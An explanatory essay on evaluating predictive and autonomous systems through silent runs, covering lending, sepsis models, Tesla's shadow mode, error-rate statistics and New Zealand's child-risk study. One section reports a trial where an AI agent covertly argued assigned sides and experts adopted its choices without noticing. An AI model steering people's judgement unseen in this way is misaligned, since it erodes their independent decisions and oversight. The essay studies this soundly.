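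Using two groups of decision-makers can also tighten the bound without any ranking. In the lending example, the officer approved 600 of the machine's 700 choices, of whom 558 repaid and 42 defaulted. Suppose a second, more permissive group of officers handles another 1,000 applicants assigned at random. The machine again approves 700. The officers approve 610 of those 700, and 65 default. Because the two sets of applicants are alike apart from chance, at least 65 of the machine's 700 choices would default and at least 558 would repay. The number of defaults must then be between 65 and 142, rather than 42 and 142, so the machine would have at best slightly fewer defaults than the first officer's 70. D'Amour explains that combining the groups can give a tighter range than using the most lenient one alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the method in Wisconsin, treating the judge's decisions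 with and without the formula's advice as the two groups.

The most direct remedy is to approve some of the refused applicants at random and see whether they repay. If the lender picks 25 of the missing 100 and five default, the estimated rate is 20%, which is below the break-even rate of 28%. But with a sample of only 25, the true rate among such applicants could be anywhere from about 7% to 41%. The lender also loses money on the defaults. IBM Research (2021) treats this as an investment problem, in which a lender accepts losses on experimental loans in return for better decisions later. Random approval works only if the sample is large enough, later applicants resemble it, and a bad outcome is tolerable. The last condition can hold for a bank, which can write off a loan, but hardly for a hospital choosing at random which patients to send home.

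Random approval can also stop the run from being silent. If the lender chooses people because the machine would have approved them, the machine's output affects what happens to them, which violates the no-effect condition. The lender can avoid this by sampling from all 300 refused applicants without looking at the machine's decisions. About a third of the sample would then be people the machine would have approved, so the lender would need roughly three times as many experimental loans to learn the same amount.

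### When treatment prevents the predicted event

In medicine, an outcome can be misleading even when it is recorded. Suppose a model flags 100 patients who will all deteriorate unless treated. The doctors, who cannot see the alerts, recognise 60 of these patients and treat them in time. The other 40 deteriorate, so in the log 40 alerts look correct and 60 look like false alarms, although all 100 were correct. The model would seem even less accurate if the doctors had treated more of the patients in time.

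The same effect can hide a model's misses. If the model fails to flag a patient whom a doctor then saves, the patient doesn't deteriorate and the miss is counted as a correct negative. The silent run measures how patients fare under the care of alert doctors. If the hospital then relied on the model and reduced its staff, it could discover these misses only when patients stopped being rescued.

Counting every patient who received emergency treatment as a true case, whether or not she deteriorated, partly corrects this problem. This assumes that the treatment was necessary, and cautious doctors treat many patients who would have been fine without it. The Toronto intensive care plan avoids that assumption by using independent bedside estimates, but it depends on the trainees' judgement.

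### When the model reads the doctors' suspicions

Although doctors can't see the model's output during a silent run, their actions can still affect it. A model connected to the live record receives each new test order and prescription, often within minutes. Doctors order tests because they suspect something, so the model can score well by detecting their suspicion.

Treatment can also be visible in an image. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest drain, and the drain shows up on later X-rays. Stanford AI Lab points out that a diagnostic program matters most for patients who have the fluid but no drain yet. A program that has learned to rely on drains may do well on average but miss the fluid in these patients.

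In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters for a sepsis model that many American hospitals used. The model, made by the medical records company Epic Systems, gave each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. The researchers examined 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They took the highest score in each stay as the model's prediction and counted a score of six or more as an alert.

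The researchers then repeated the calculation, each time leaving out more of the late predictions. The strictest version used only scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis and before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Any of these orders can indicate that someone suspects sepsis, and in 85% of the sepsis cases at least one came before the patient met the criteria.

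| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign that clinicians had responded | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same scores for the same patients gave an AUROC of 0.87, which suggests a good model, and one of 0.47, which is no better than guessing. Blood cultures made the largest difference: the AUROC was 0.53 when the researchers dropped only the predictions made after a culture order, and 0.61 when they dropped only those made after an order for fluids. This fits the explanation that the model depended on clinicians' suspicion, since doctors tend to order a blood culture when they strongly suspect an infection. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Jenna Wiens, who led the research, told reporters that some of the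 model's data probably encoded that suspicion, perhaps unintentionally.

Copying explains only part of the decline. The record also contains less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. To test this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The 0.06 difference between the two drops is probably a better guide to Epic's dependence on clinicians than its full drop of 0.15.

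Using the highest score in each stay may also have put the model at a disadvantage. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, so their scores had little time to rise, whereas the typical patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours. This difference could help explain an AUROC below 0.5.

These results come from one hospital and an old version of the model. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and published evidence of better patient outcomes. EHRIntelligence reported that Epic later released version 2.0. Evaluators can make the same comparison in any silent run that records the times of predictions and clinical orders. The comparison assumes that an order is a sign of suspicion, which is less certain where lactate tests are routine.

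Input leakage is a particular problem for systems meant to act autonomously. If a model uses doctors' early orders as inputs, its accuracy in the silent run depends partly on the doctors' judgement. Once the model replaces that judgement, doctors may stop placing those orders, and the model loses the information that made it look accurate.

### When the recorded road runs out

In driving, the missing outcome is a whole sequence of events. Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second and the silent system would head two degrees further left than the driver does. After two seconds, the system's car would be about 1.7 metres to the left, roughly half the width of a lane. But the cameras recorded the road from the driver's position, and the people in other cars responded to the car where it actually was. Once the two paths separate, the recording no longer shows what would have happened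 if the system had been driving.

The silent system's errors also don't affect the images it receives next, because the driver controls the car and the system plans again from wherever the driver has taken it. A system that always steers slightly too far left could agree closely with the driver at every moment, because the driver keeps the car in the lane. If the system were steering, the small errors would add up and the car could leave the road. Engineers call a test closed-loop if the system's actions change its later inputs, and open-loop if they don't, as in a test on fixed recordings or a silent run in a car.

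Tesla announced its shadow mode in October 2016 as a way to compare its software with human drivers. According to Techyes (2016), the car would record when the software would have acted, and after an accident Tesla could check whether the software would have avoided it. Tesla also planned to look for accidents the software would have caused. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said the data would show "a material improvement in the accident rate over manually driven cars". He thought regulators would then be comfortable approving the system.

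Tesla described the comparison more modestly in a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which Automotive Testing Technology International published in February 2018. Tesla wrote that data from hundreds of thousands of customers' cars allowed it to compare new features with its existing driver-assistance system and with "how drivers actually drive". It presented this as an efficient way to develop the technology. By 2019 the fleet had grown to 425,000 cars, and Tesla said it could test many millions of miles a day this way, according to Axios' *How to train a self-driving car*. Several experts told Axios that an independent body should assess each company's safety claims.

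Shadow mode works well for finding situations where the software and the driver disagree, which are valuable for development. An accident rate is much harder to obtain. The software's accidents would be the human accidents it failed to prevent, plus new ones it caused. For a recorded crash, engineers can often estimate whether braking a second earlier would have stopped the car in time, because the answer depends mainly on speed and distance. But the new accidents would have happened on journeys that a human driver completed safely, so no recording contains them. They correspond to the 100 loans that only the machine would have made, and engineers can't count them even with billions of miles of shadow driving.

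Simulation can show how events might have continued if the machine had acted. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) describes a simulator that recreates the situation from recorded movements, then lets the automated car act while the other vehicle keeps to its predetermined path. This is simple and repeatable, but it assumes that the other driver would not react. If the automated car brakes early, the simulated car behind may run into it, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. The simulation can also miss a danger, such as a sudden swerve that would have startled a real driver into making a mistake.

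*VP-AutoTest* (2025) presents a platform that also simulates the traffic. It addresses a similar gap in road tests, where a safety driver who distrusts the system takes over too early and nobody learns whether it would have coped. After the takeover, the software simulates the surrounding traffic, and the driving system keeps interacting with it. The other vehicles can respond, but the result depends on how closely the simulated drivers resemble real ones. Engineers can check this by simulating what the human driver did and comparing the result with the recording. Even a perfect match would test the simulator only on the path the human took, but the system's safety depends on the paths it would have chosen. Tesla's *Article 39* page, in its later case for European approval, instead compares event rates from cars that the system was driving under human supervision.

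## From a good silent record to permission to act alone

Imagine that a hospital's X-ray program has done well in a silent run, and the board now wants it to report normal images without a radiologist. The argument for this has five premises:

1. The system did well in the silent run.
2. The cases in live use will resemble the cases in the run.
3. The output will have the same role in live use that the test assumed.
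4. Any serious failure, even a rare one, would have appeared in the run.
5. The hospital will deploy the version it tested.

If all five premises are true, the system will probably do well on its own. Someone still has to decide how well is good enough, preferably before seeing the results. The silent run is direct evidence for only the first premise.

### The task and the cases

The first premise can be false if the scoring is poor, for instance when selective labels hide the outcomes that matter. Even when true, it can mislead, because a silent run scores one task, and the person who does that task often does others at the same time. *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI* (Sullivan, 2026) gives the example of screening for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. A doctor examining the retina may also notice a swollen optic nerve. A program built to find retinopathy may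 not report the swelling, and a silent run that scores only retinopathy would not count this as an error.

Sullivan therefore wants trials to compare the whole course of care with and without the AI, including how long people wait and whether those with a positive result get treatment. This comparison can also favour the AI, because a program that screens people on the spot may reach patients who would never have seen a specialist. A silent run can't measure that benefit because nobody acts on the results. The hospital can address the objection by listing everything the doctor does besides the scored task and keeping a person to do those things.

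On the second premise, a silent run can improve on many formal trials by including every case that arrives. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that about five of 12 registered trials of AI heart devices excluded pregnant women. A run at the hospital where the system will work avoids such exclusions, at least at first. But patients and equipment change, as the image formats did in the Toronto kidney trial, and a hospital group may extend the permission to sites that were not part of the run.

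Letting a system act alone can itself change the cases it receives, for instance when loan applicants learn which answers it accepts. The best response is to keep comparing live cases with those from the silent run and to suspend the system if they diverge. There is little experience of doing this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found only 18 studies or reports on clinical AI after development, and it classes silent runs separately from monitoring in live use so that readers don't confuse the two.

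### How people respond to the output

A silent run hides the output, so it can't show how people will respond to it. This is a serious gap in the third premise if a person will review the output in live use. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) says people usually assume that experts who delegate work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. In October 2026 the company published a randomised trial that tested this assumption.

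In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference (using data to work out what causes what) to analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent. Cornelißen (2026) describes the task in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*. Each participant spent about an hour estimating how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then recommended expanding or ending the programme. The participants made four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each between two defensible options.

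A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour on each of the four choices and on the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, falsify nothing, and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The participants didn't know the agent had been assigned a side.

On the four choices of method, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

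The direct effect on the final recommendation was weaker, at 17 percentage points, and could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the conclusion also depends on the choice of method. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned sides alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

If the same agent had run silently beside the same analysts, it would have agreed with them on about half of the choices, because the side it argued for was random. When the analysts could see its arguments, they agreed with it on 86%. A team with only the silent log would have badly misjudged what the analysts would decide in live use.

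The trial doesn't show that experts would accept clearly bad advice, because both options were reasonable and following the agent was not a mistake. People may also defer more readily in a one-hour exercise about imaginary farms than in their own work. Cornelißen notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

A second trial, published in November 2026, tested what happens when the advice is wrong. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy in steps. It was right 90% of the time in the first ten cases, then 60%,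 then 50%, and in the last ten it was always wrong.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, a common suggestion for keeping people alert. Those first answers did not become significantly less accurate as the trial went on, so the decline came from the AI's advice. Answering first didn't protect this group, which scored 52% in the last block, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly.

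Physicians lost confidence in their own diagnoses faster than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure may have led the physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI. If so, a good silent record that justifies live use could also lead reviewers to doubt themselves, making them less likely to notice when the system fails.

This was a laboratory test with no patient to examine, and the AI failed faster and more completely than most systems would. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, so they can't tell how much of the final result came from the wrong advice.

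The best reply to both trials is that people don't always follow a machine. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews evidence from courts and concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. How much people follow a system therefore has to be measured in the setting where it will be used. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes planting known errors among the cases and counting how many reviewers catch. A hospital doing this would need a safeguard to stop planted errors from reaching patients.

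### When nobody reviews the output

If the system will act without review, most of this objection doesn't apply. Nobody is there to follow its advice too readily, and the output that takes effect is the same kind that the silent run logged. In this respect, a silent run is better evidence about a fully autonomous system than about one that advises people.

Some writers even argue that human review makes a good system worse. Medical Economics quotes a JAMA article by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, who argue that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also outperforms the two together. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical tasks, perhaps many, by 2030. One reason, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, is that doctors often reject correct suggestions in favour of their first impressions.

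The heart-sound trial contains evidence for both sides. In the first block, the AI alone was right 90% of the time and the physicians using it 81%, so their involvement lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points. In the last block, the AI alone would have scored zero, but the physicians scored 58%, which means they overruled it in 58% of cases.

These figures give a rough break-even point. Let *q* be the share of cases in which the AI has failed completely, and assume that it is 90% accurate in the rest. Review lowers accuracy by 8.6 points in the good cases and raises it by 58.3 in the bad ones, so it improves average accuracy only if 58.3*q* is greater than 8.6(1 − *q*), that is, if *q* is above about 13%. A hospital that could detect a complete failure quickly would stay far below that level, so its patients would on average get more accurate results without the reviewer.

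The calculation weights all errors equally, and it depends on someone noticing the failure. Sullivan points out that an autonomous system can repeat an error at scale because no clinician looks at each result. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to detect such failures, because they can monitor many cases at once. But they need something to compare the machine's decisions with, and the human decisions used in the silent run are no longer made once the machine acts alone. The hospital could keep asking doctors to judge a random sample of cases without seeing the machine's answer, and log their verdicts for comparison while the machine's decisions stand.

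### Failures too rare to appear

A clean silent record says less about rare failures than it seems to. Let *p* be the probability of a serious error in any one case. If the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no serious error in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean run, at 95% confidence, is the one that would have produced a clean run only 5% of the time:

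(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 cases, the limit is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If the system then handles 100,000 cases a year, it could make serious errors in up to about 100 of them.

| Cases without a serious error | Highest rate compatible with the run | Serious errors in 100,000 cases |
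|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 167 | About 600 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 100 |
| 13,802 (the size of the Manchester run) | 1 in 4,600 | About 22 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 10 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 |

The true rate could be far below this limit, or even zero. But moderately high rates are easy to miss. If the true rate were 1 in 3,000, or about 33 errors a year, a run of 3,000 cases would still contain no errors 37% of the time.

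The calculation also assumes that the team would recognise every serious error in the log. If its checks find only half of them, the limit doubles to 2 in 1,000. The assumption of independence is harder to defend, because one cause can make a program fail in many cases at once, as the change of image format did in Toronto. The evidence about failures of this kind depends on how many such changes happened during the run. A two-month run might include one software update, and the hospital can't learn much about the next update from 3,000 cases processed after that one.

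The strongest answer is that people make rare errors too, so the machine has to be compared with them, not with perfection. Even 3,000 cases can be enough for this comparison. If doctors made nine serious errors and the machine made none, the doctors' true rate is probably at least 1.6 in 1,000, which is above the machine's upper limit of 1 in 1,000. If the doctors made only two errors, their rate could be as low as about 1 in 8,000, and the run can't show which is safer.

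Developers can also look for rare failures by testing the system on unusual past cases or on constructed ones. This takes much less time than waiting for 300,000 patients, but it finds only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought to test for.

### When the version changes

The fifth premise is under the organisation's control, yet it often fails. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that software changes so fast that a version may be obsolete by the time its trial ends. The organisation could freeze the system, but it would forgo repairs and improvements.

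A better solution is to run each new version silently beside the one in use, as software engineers do. The team can also replay the logged cases. If the new version gives the same output in 2,970 of 3,000 old cases, people need to examine only the 30 that differ. But the comparison becomes weaker after the first version has begun to act alone. The new version is then compared with the old one instead of with a person, so a fault that both versions share will not appear as a disagreement. The team can also see only the outcomes that the old version's decisions allowed to occur.

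Not every update needs a full new run. Sullivan wants ethics reviewers to specify in advance which changes require fresh validation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a similar scheme that lets a developer submit a plan for later changes to an AI device.

### Staged release and random display

The organisation needs evidence from live use to reduce the remaining uncertainty about use and rare failures, and the safest way to get it is to start with a small share of cases. If the true rate of serious errors is 1 in 1,000, a first stage of 2,000 cases will contain two on average, with an 86% chance of at least one. The organisation would probably discover the problem after about two failures instead of 100 in the first year. If the first stage has no serious errors, the 5,000 cases so far lower the upper limit on the error rate to 6 in 10,000.

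These benefits depend on someone checking all 2,000 outcomes. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises a lighter scheme from the scholar Nicholson Price, who proposes testing medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians and then auditing random samples after release. Such testing suits autonomous systems well because it tests them as they will be used. The audits, however, would be much better at finding common errors than rare ones. If a system made 100 serious errors in 100,000 cases, an audit of 1,000 random cases would have a 37% chance of missing them all.

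A staged release can also be a randomised trial. In a stepped-wedge trial, all the clinics start without the system and begin using it in a random order, so in any month some clinics have it and others serve as a comparison. This separates the effect of the AI from other changes over time. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, a review of 31 randomised trials, found only two of this kind. Among the trials that enrolled patients, the median enrolment was 455. Even if the AI had been used on all 455 patients without seriously harming any, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 150 by the rule of three, so a randomised trial doesn't remove the need for monitoring.

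In another design, the system computes an output for every case but shows it to the decision-maker in only a random half. The Nairobi clinics did this by assigning clinicians to two groups. The difference between the halves shows the effect of showing people the output.

The bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, used this design for individual cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests. The people arrested didn't know which group their cases were in, so the recommendation could affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision.

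Randomisation also solves part of the selective-labels problem, because the share of people who would have behaved well if released without cash bail differs between the two groups only by chance. If seeing the recommendation leads the judge to release two more of these people per hundred without cash bail, the judge must also be demanding cash needlessly from two fewer per hundred. The researchers can therefore calculate the change in the judge's error rate, even though they can't calculate the error rate itself.

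| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Judge alone and judge with the recommendation | Agreement with the formula rose from 70% to 75.5%, with no significant change in the judge's errors |
| Formula alone and judge alone | The formula would have demanded cash needlessly more often, and it made significantly more errors in predicting missed court dates and violent crime |
| Formula alone and judge with the recommendation | Results similar to those for the judge alone |

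The judge demanded cash in about 25% of cases with or without the recommendation, whereas following the formula would have meant demanding it in about 36%. This judge was far less easily influenced than the analysts in Anthropic's trial, so a silent run would have predicted the judge's decisions in live use fairly well, but it would not have supported letting the formula decide.

The strength of that second conclusion depends on how bad one kind of error is relative to the other. For missed court dates, the data favoured the judge if a needless demand for cash was at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then failed to appear. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35 times. Many people would consider a violent crime more than three times as bad as needless cash bail, and for them the trial does not settle the question.

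The trial had no group in which the formula decided alone, so the researchers could only calculate limits for its performance. The results also come from interim data from a single county. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that a large language model would also have done worse than the judge, but their paper is from 2024, and current models are much stronger.

They also propose a rule for partial autonomy, under which the machine's decision is followed only in the kinds of cases where it would do better than the person even on the least favourable assumption about the missing outcomes. This is cautious because it leaves the person in charge wherever the data are unclear. It could still let a hospital automate decisions on some X-rays, or a lender decisions on some loans, without allowing it for all of them.

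### What organisations have relied on

Tesla's case for approval in Europe contains no silent-run data, although the company once presented its shadow mode as a way to convince regulators. Tesla lists eight studies in support of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a system that steers and brakes while a driver watches the road. All eight concern the system when it was switched on, and they cover mileage, warning signs (such as emergency braking), lane changes, driver fatigue, collisions, tests by company engineers, fixed routes and speed.

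The collision study compares cars driven by the system with Teslas that people drove with safety features such as automatic braking. Serious collisions were 40% to 69% less frequent with the system, depending on the type of road. Tesla acknowledges that it didn't adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers choose when to switch the system on, and if they tend to use it on easier journeys, that explains some of the difference.

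Tesla engineers drove 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision caused by the system. By the rule of three, this record is still compatible with one such collision every 264,000 miles. On fixed routes in six cities, the system passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests and failed about 77. Tesla classed none of the failures as critical to safety.

Unlike in a silent run, the software controlled the car in these studies, so its actions had consequences. But a driver was there to correct it, and Tesla itself lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for the low collision rates. The studies are therefore relevant to the supervised system for which Tesla sought approval, but they can't show how safe that system would be without a driver.

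Medical AI often reaches the market with less evidence from live use. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 to a registered trial, and in only three of those trials was the main measure an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission. Three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial of any kind. Most AI devices qualify by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, which doesn't require a new clinical trial.

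The survey probably undercounts the evidence. It relied on public registers and didn't search systematically for unregistered studies, so it could easily have missed silent runs. It also didn't record which devices act on their own, and a missing outcome trial matters less for a program that measures an image than for one that replaces a diagnosis. Still, if a manufacturer keeps good studies private, hospitals can't judge them.

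Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three stages of evidence: tests on varied past data before authorisation, a study of at least 500 patients in real clinical work around the time of authorisation, and, after authorisation, a trial of at least 2,000 patients that measures outcomes that matter to them. This would be a large improvement. But even if a trial of 2,000 patients found no serious errors, the true rate could still be 1 in 667, so monitoring would need to continue after the trial.

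As with driving software, a silent run of an AI agent that carries out computer tasks can log the first step the agent would take but not the rest of the job. A one-step decision, such as whether to grant a refund, is easy to test silently, but a 20-step software repair is not, unless the agent can work on a copy of the system.

Anthropic relied on another kind of evidence in August 2026, when it let its coding agent act without asking for approval by default. According to the company's launch post, quoted by the blogger mvidmar, users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, human reviewers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the automatic mode caught 89%. mvidmar also found a second Anthropic post whose approval rate differed by four percentage points, and neither post explained what Anthropic was counting.

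The 97% approval rate is no substitute for a silent record, because the users saw each request before they judged it, and the experiment suggests that many people approve almost anything. The catch rates are much better evidence for autonomy. The automatic mode missed 11% of dangerous commands, while the reviewers missed 86%, about eight times as many. The number of accidents in live use also depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous, and people may give it riskier work once it stops asking for approval.

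A company could instead grant permission separately for each type of action and set the standard by how much damage an error would do. For an action it can easily reverse, such as adding a label to a customer's message, it might accept one serious error in 100, which requires about 300 silent cases without a serious error. For a payment it can't recover, it might accept no more than one in 10,000, which requires about 30,000 such cases.

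## Whether watching without acting is harmless

During a silent run, an organisation may hold thousands of predictions about real people without acting on any of them. Engineers usually treat this as the safe option, because a hidden output can't mislead anybody. In 2014, officials in New Zealand planned a silent run with predictions of child abuse, and many people thought the plan was monstrous.

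### The New Zealand newborn study

In 2012 the New Zealand government promised to test whether a statistical model could identify children at risk of abuse or neglect before anyone had reported a concern. A team led by the economist Rhema Vaithianathan had built an early version from welfare and child-protection records. The Ministry of Social Development's *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children* (2014) describes a later version, which researchers tested on children born in 2007. They scored each child using records available around the time of birth, then checked whether the authorities had recorded a confirmed finding of maltreatment by age five. Of the 3,114 children with the highest scores, about 5% of the total, 31% had such a finding. This group contained 32% of all the children with a finding, so its rate was about six times the average.

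The ministry then proposed a silent run. Officials would score all the babies born in 2015, about 60,000, and link records on the babies, their parents and their siblings every week or fortnight for two years. They would then count how many high-scoring children had come to the attention of the authorities. According to McLean's *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study*, the application to the ethics committee also proposed comparing the model with human decisions, by checking its list of infants against a list of those whose families the local health boards had identified as candidates for intensive help.

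Vaithianathan told RNZ (*Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'*, 2015) that she couldn't see what a silent test would add to a test on past records. But officials wanted to know two things that past records are a poor guide to. According to the Ministry of Social Development's question-and-answer page, *Predictive Modelling*, these were whether government records would arrive in time to be useful and how many of the high-scoring babies existing services would already have found.

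The ministry asked the committee to hear the application in secret. It cited a part of the Official Information Act that protects confidential advice given by ministers and officials, because nobody had yet decided to go ahead. This reason is unrelated to the validity of the results.

The ministry had also commissioned two scientific reviewers to give the committee differing views. Nevil Pierse, a public health statistician at the University of Otago, wanted the whole study stopped. He praised its design but saw little value in predicting abuse slightly better when the causes lay in poverty and related problems, and he called the research largely an "excuse for inaction". He also expected the model to repeat existing biases, because it would learn only from abuse that the authorities had detected. Aron Shlonsky, a professor of social work at the University of Melbourne, found the proposal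 "very compelling". He argued that a model could reduce individual bias and direct scarce help to the right families, but that prediction would be useless without effective services. Pierse's objection matters even if the study would have harmed nobody, because a study that can't produce useful knowledge has no benefit to justify even a small risk.

The committee never considered either review. In November 2014 the new minister for social development, Anne Tolley, received a briefing paper that required her only to note progress. She wrote on it, "not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats", and ordered the work to stop. The ministry withdrew the application, and the public learned of the decision in July 2015.

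Bukowitz and O'Loughlin (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, interviewed Tolley and concluded that she had wrongly thought the ministry would withhold services from high-risk children for two years to see whether the predictions came true. Others understood the plan in much the same way. UNICEF NZ's *Predictive risk model in the prevention of child abuse* condemned a "gross disregard for the rights and safety of vulnerable children". Ardern (2015), then the opposition's spokesperson for children, attacked the government in *Bennett's legacy a test for Tolley* for planning to leave high-risk newborns without intervention. The Children's Commissioner, Russell Wills, thought the officials meant well but said that no ethics committee in the country would accept a rule against intervening when the risk was high.

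The Ministry of Social Development's *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling* states that the police and child-protection staff would have kept acting on every report, and that all children would have received the usual support. Tolley's critics could fairly call this part of her objection a mistake. But the ministry also recorded her narrower concern about producing risk scores in real time and doing nothing beyond the usual services. That is a fairly accurate description of the plan, and of most silent runs.

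As an exception, the plan would have allowed an independent Data and Safety Monitoring Board to "recommend and require intervention", for example where a child's risk was very high. This barely came up in the public argument, so both sides were mostly debating a study that allowed less intervention than the one officials had designed.

Tolley did approve a smaller test. Social workers would judge anonymised past cases, half with the model's score and half without, and the ministry would compare their decisions with an expert panel's view. The ministry planned to prepare 20 cases and use eight of them. Such a test puts no child at risk, but it can't show whether predictions about newborn babies come true.

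### Dare's defence

The philosopher Tim Dare defended the study in a newspaper column in August 2015, which a website later reprinted below Crampton's *The stakes are too high for this much stupidity* (2023). With an unstated premise filled in, his argument is:

1. Every child would receive exactly the same services as without the study.
2. The government would collect the data in any case.
3. A study of this kind can harm children only by changing their services or by asking something of their families.
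4. Therefore the study posed no risk to the children.

Medical researchers use similar reasoning. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials partly because they do not affect clinical decisions, which reduces safety concerns.

Dare accepted that consent from every family was probably impossible and that an independent ethics review might have refused permission for the study. He objected that a ten-word note had ended the study before anyone could hold that review. Ballantyne (2021), in *Not on My Watch!*, points out that Dare had an interest in the tool, because he had worked with the team behind it and written the ministry's ethical review. This involvement is a reason to check his premises carefully.

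The first premise is nearly true, since the only change would have been extra help if the monitoring board demanded it. The second is true of the records but not of the scores, because without the study no government file would have contained a number for each baby's risk of abuse. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is also the easiest to dispute.

Stopping a study can also do harm, by leaving a bad service as it is. The economist Eric Crampton argues that Tolley's decision harmed New Zealand children. Vaithianathan's team took its work to Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where, he writes, a randomised trial found that the system cut hospital admissions of children by a third. That system gives its scores to staff who are deciding how to respond to a report about a child, so the result supports using a score at that point. It is weaker evidence for scoring every newborn,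 and almost no evidence about doing so silently.

### How a silent score can wrong a family

People can be wronged without being harmed. If a clerk reads a neighbour's medical file out of curiosity and never mentions it, the neighbour is no worse off, but most people would say the clerk had wronged her. Dare (2013) accepts something like this in his review, *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment*. He says the model threatens moral rights to privacy and confidentiality, although he thinks the benefits could outweigh this. One of the government advisers Ballantyne interviewed was mainly worried about the surveillance of whole groups without their consent.

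The clerk has no good reason to look, whereas the ministry wanted to protect children, so the comparison shows only that watching without acting can wrong someone. It also matters whose data the study would use. The New Zealand Family Violence Clearinghouse's *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling* (2015) reports that 82% of the early model's 132 variables concerned the main caregiver or that person's partner, including whether the caregiver had been abused as a child. A high score is therefore largely a judgement about the parents, who would be stigmatised if anyone found out.

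A leak could do this on a large scale. If the 2015 scores had been as accurate as those in the earlier test, about 2,070 of the 3,000 highest-scoring babies would have had no confirmed maltreatment by age five. Some of them might have suffered undetected abuse, but a leaked list would have cast suspicion on all 3,000 families. The application listed a breach of confidentiality as a possible harm.

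Data can also acquire new uses without a leak. After the feasibility study, the ministry made the research data available for other approved research and agreed a new date for deleting its own copy. The National Ethics Advisory Committee had recommended sharing the data, but the case still shows that data can stay in use after their first purpose has ended. In a silent run, the organisation can reduce the danger by keeping scores away from front-line staff and setting a deletion date in advance. It still has to score the whole group, because it needs the low scores to find out whom the model misses.

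### Whether a score creates a duty to act

The most serious objection to Dare is that a study can be morally wrong even if it makes nobody in it worse off. Cyphers, Krishnasamy and Weintraub, in *AI and Incidental Findings*, apply an example from the philosopher Peter Singer to radiology. A man walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. If he walks on, the child is no worse off than if he had never come by, but he has still done something terrible, because he could have saved her and only muddied his clothes.

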